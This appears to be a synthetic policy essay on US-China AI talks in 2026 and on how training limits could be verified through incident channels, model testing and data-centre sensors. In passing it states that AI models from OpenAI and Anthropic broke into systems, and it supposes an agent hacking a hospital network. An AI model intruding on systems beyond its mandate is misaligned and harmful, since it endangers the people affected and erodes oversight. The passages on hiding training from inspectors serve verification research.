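4*q* ≥ 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* ≥ 2/3.

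Inspections that raised its confidence from 50% to 70% would therefore change its decision, even without any threat of punishment. But if it thought winning the race alone was worth 5 units instead of 3, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, and inspections would help only if a penalty followed. Donald Trump's public comments are closer to this second case. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he told reporters in November, "Whoever wins SI wins," where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

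### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

When the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Trump seemed to rule out anything more just before his summit with Xi Jinping in Washington. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*).

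The summit still produced two commitments. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that China's foreign ministry described both in similar terms. But VOA reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet operating and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

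Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

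The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, and that the Americans haven't explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

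Even a precise rule that humans must stay in charge of military AI would be hard to verify. Inspectors would need to see how a military command system works, and an officer who approved every machine recommendation within seconds might technically comply. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work in practice.

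Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reported that he did not say what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement doesn't necessarily contradict his APEC speech, since he may reject international regulators but accept a deal between the two leading powers. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

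Presidents Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce. A broad agreement on AI there would be surprising. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press other members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

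As of early December, the two governments have agreed to notify each other of incidents but are not known to have a working system. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models, but the reported results don't include an exchange. No reported agreement lets either government inspect the other's models or data centres. Notification and shared methods would give each government information that the other chose to provide, and inspections would let it check whether that information was true.

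### How monitoring looks from different capitals

The table applies the four conditions to each group of states. The entries are inferences from public positions, because governments rarely say what they would accept in a private negotiation.

| Condition | United States | China | European Union | States without frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is shared | Partly accepted | Accepted in public statements | Accepted in law | Often accepted |
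| Rivals will match restraint | Doubtful | Doubtful | Depends on the US and China | Depends on the US and China |
| Secrets and any lead are safe | Probably the main obstacle | Serious obstacle, especially at state sites | Smaller obstacle for civilian models | Few model secrets, but some host foreign data centres |
| No permanent second place | Little concern while it leads | Probably the main obstacle | Some concern | Serious concern for states that want their own AI industry |

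American officials accept that AI can be dangerous, but they often attribute the danger to China. Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that keeping American developers ahead is the best defence. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But if the administration believes it, American officials have a reason to inspect Chinese developers and much less reason to let Chinese inspectors examine American ones.

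Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead in AI gives him more room to approve discussions. But Chan still considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Xi has called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. In 2025, he also promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules and might be based in Shanghai, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). These proposals suggest that China would accept some international rules, particularly ones it helped to write, but they are weak evidence that it would allow foreigners to install sensors in its data centres.

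China also has a reason to reject a limit on training while it is behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. American export controls make agreement harder. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those rented abroad, according to AsiaOne. China might ask for more chips in return for accepting a limit, as non-nuclear states received access to civilian nuclear technology, but that would reduce the United States' advantage.

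With its AI Act, the EU has shown that it is willing to demand deep access to foreign companies' models. It is less clear whether European governments would accept the same access themselves. European developers already answer to the AI Office, so civilian inspections would add less of a burden. But the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a European army would probably be as reluctant as an American one to open its systems to inspectors.

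Countries without frontier developers have the most to gain from inspections, because they depend on what foreign companies tell them. Canada, which has an AI industry but none of the leading frontier developers, supports international rules. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, said at APEC that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk". Countries in this position have few model secrets to protect, but those that host data centres for foreign companies would also have to admit inspectors. They may also worry that a limit on training would let the United States and China keep their most capable models while preventing anyone else from building one.

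### Who wants to slow AI development?

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to coordinate a slowdown, which is a smaller request than a slowdown itself. Amodo describes the letter in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it would benefit if governments agreed to be monitored.

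In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedded evaluators, also called for companies to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate globally. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

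A second essay in November set out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That month, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people.

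These endorsements make an agreement easier to imagine, since governments would face less resistance from the companies they regulate. But a company has a commercial reason to prefer a rule that also binds its competitors. Supporting a common pace doesn't commit a developer to admitting Chinese inspectors, and no company can make that decision for the US government.

Britain is seeking an international agreement to address the concern. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts the G20 in November 2027. He proposed that humans should keep control of AI systems, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit from the technology.

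The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham cited a letter in which the UK AI Security Institute warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami summit, which could give negotiators something more precise to discuss than "guardrails".

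British officials may begin with a group of willing countries, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a report by Politico. But the article also reports that Burnham is expected to avoid any major move in Miami and start with private talks. A smaller group could agree on standards and accept each other's tests, but it couldn't establish whether the United States or China was complying with a limit on training.

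### The case against an agreement

A government with a lead in AI may fear that any restraint will help its rivals catch up. This risk depends on how long cheating could go undetected. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China and both countries agree to stop training larger models. If China secretly continues and inspectors discover this after three months, the United States loses about three months of its lead, provided it can resume training immediately. If inspectors never discover it, the whole lead could disappear. The risk is smaller when the lead is long and detection is fast, though a sudden improvement in training methods could let a rival catch up faster than expected.

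Supporters of an agreement can also reply that many safety rules don't require anyone to slow down. Reporting an incident takes little time compared with training a frontier model. And a lead in AI doesn't protect a country from accidents at its own companies.

Some opponents worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. The highest levels of audit would cost several million dollars a year, a small expense for OpenAI but a large one for a start-up. Leading developers could support such rules to keep out new competitors, or argue for restricting openly published models, which would protect their own sales. Governments could reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies, as California largely does, and by not letting developers choose their own auditors. But governments would still need advice on technical standards from people who work for those developers.

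An agreement could also concentrate power. If two governments controlled who could train the largest models, they might use that control to protect their own companies or keep other countries dependent on them. An international agency able to switch off chips would be dangerous if one state gained influence over it. These risks would be smaller if the agency had a narrow mandate and needed several parties' approval for any shutdown, and if the agreement had a fixed renewal date. Racing to build advanced AI carries a similar danger, since the winner could end up with far more power than an inspection agency would have.

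Monitoring might become surveillance, since detailed records of who rents chips and what they run could expose companies' research or help a government watch its critics. Amodo proposes "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a short list of claims that outsiders can check, while the model weights, training data and customer data stay hidden. For example, inspectors might learn only that a group of chips was running inference. This approach faces the conflict between transparency and security described earlier, and developers have not yet shown that it works at the scale of a frontier data centre.

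Distrust is harder to overcome, because past governments have signed agreements while running secret weapons programmes. Lim and Kok mention American accusations that China has stolen AI technology, which make a Chinese declaration less credible in Washington. China could likewise suspect American inspectors of collecting targets. Verification is meant to address this distrust, but current methods probably couldn't find a hidden site of 10,000 chips. The two governments would therefore be wise to start with promises that would do limited harm if one side broke them and wasn't caught immediately.

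### What can the United Nations do?

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. They review existing research and write an annual report that is meant to inform policy without recommending particular rules. Governments and other participants discuss the findings at the dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

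The panel could help countries agree that the danger is shared. It could also assess which monitoring methods work, giving smaller states evidence from a source that neither the United States nor China controls. Countries such as Kenya can take part in the dialogue, but not in a meeting between Trump and Xi.

Neither UN body can demand access to a model, enter a data centre or punish a violation. Their mandate also excludes military AI, which includes some of the projects that rivals fear most. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, so American officials may give its conclusions little weight. The UN bodies could help governments work towards an agreement, but governments would need a separate treaty to set up inspections.

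### A sequence of small steps

Rival governments could begin by exchanging incident reports, then share test methods, then test each other's models, and finally monitor data centres. Each step would require them to reveal more than the last.

**Incident reports.** Suppose an OpenAI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, warns that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion isn't a deliberate attack. The channel could help, but only if American officials know what happened. California gives developers up to 15 days to report most incidents to the state, so China might discover the intrusion long before American officials could explain it.

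Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would depend on domestic rules requiring large AI developers to report serious incidents to their own governments. The two sides would also have to decide which incidents warranted a warning and assign technical staff to run it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says news of incidents affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

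Incident reports could also give each side some evidence of the other's honesty. If China independently detected ten intrusions by American agents and the United States had already reported nine of them, China would have more reason to trust future reports. This evidence would be limited, because a government might disclose only the incidents it expected the other side to discover, or report accidents honestly while hiding a forbidden training run.

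The two governments could compare how they measure a model's ability to hack or help make biological weapons. They could do this without exchanging dangerous questions, and could start with tests that have exact answers. The early exercises between allied institutes show that even cooperative teams need practice before their scores match. Tests of hacking might still reveal which software flaws a government considers important, so negotiators should expect each side to withhold some methods.

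American and Chinese institutes could first test the same two openly published models, one from each country, and compare their logs. Neither developer would have to reveal new secrets. If the institutes could explain most of their disagreements, they could then test a closed commercial model at a protected site. They would probably test military models much later, if at all.

Each country might allow sensors at one small civilian data centre, using equipment that engineers from both countries had inspected. Operators could then try to disguise training while inspectors tried to detect it. This would provide much better evidence than a test by one cooperative company, without exposing either country's largest data centres.

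The main advantage of this sequence is that an early failure would do little harm. Sisson thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation, but McGuire suspects that September's results were already close to the most that the current relationship allows. If McGuire is right, governments may not get past the first step, the hotline, for some time.

The sequence could also be too slow. If each step took a year, governments would not begin monitoring data centres until the fourth year, when the important models might be much more capable or need far less compute to train. Governments could prepare for later steps before finishing earlier ones, for example by registering chips and developing sensors while diplomats were still deciding what counts as an incident.

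### Should verification research come before an agreement?

Negotiators can't make a convincing promise about training if nobody knows how to check it. If governments signed an agreement in 2028 and the five years of work that Harack and colleagues considered necessary began only then, the agreement might depend largely on trust until 2033. Starting earlier would give governments more choices during a crisis, even if they never used the equipment.

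Some of this research has begun. Amodo is building a pilot system that records network traffic and re-runs work from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes its results more useful than a company's own demonstration.

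Better technology may go unused if governments lack the political will to install it, and chip manufacturers have little reason to build features that no customer or regulator requires. Researchers also need to know which promises governments want to check, because some tools can verify only one kind of claim, and Amodo asks governments and companies for guidance on this. China might require years of inspection before accepting a device designed without Chinese engineers.

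Nuclear testing offers a precedent for combining the two approaches. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped resolve doubts about how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests, which took effect in 1990. The scientists needed the measuring equipment, but they could use it only because both governments had invited them in.

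An AI version could be much less sensitive. The United States and China could each supply a few dozen older chips for a joint laboratory in a third country, where their engineers would try to hide training from each other's sensors. Neither side would have to limit its AI development or open a working data centre to inspectors. Their willingness to run even this experiment would be an early indication of how much monitoring they might accept.
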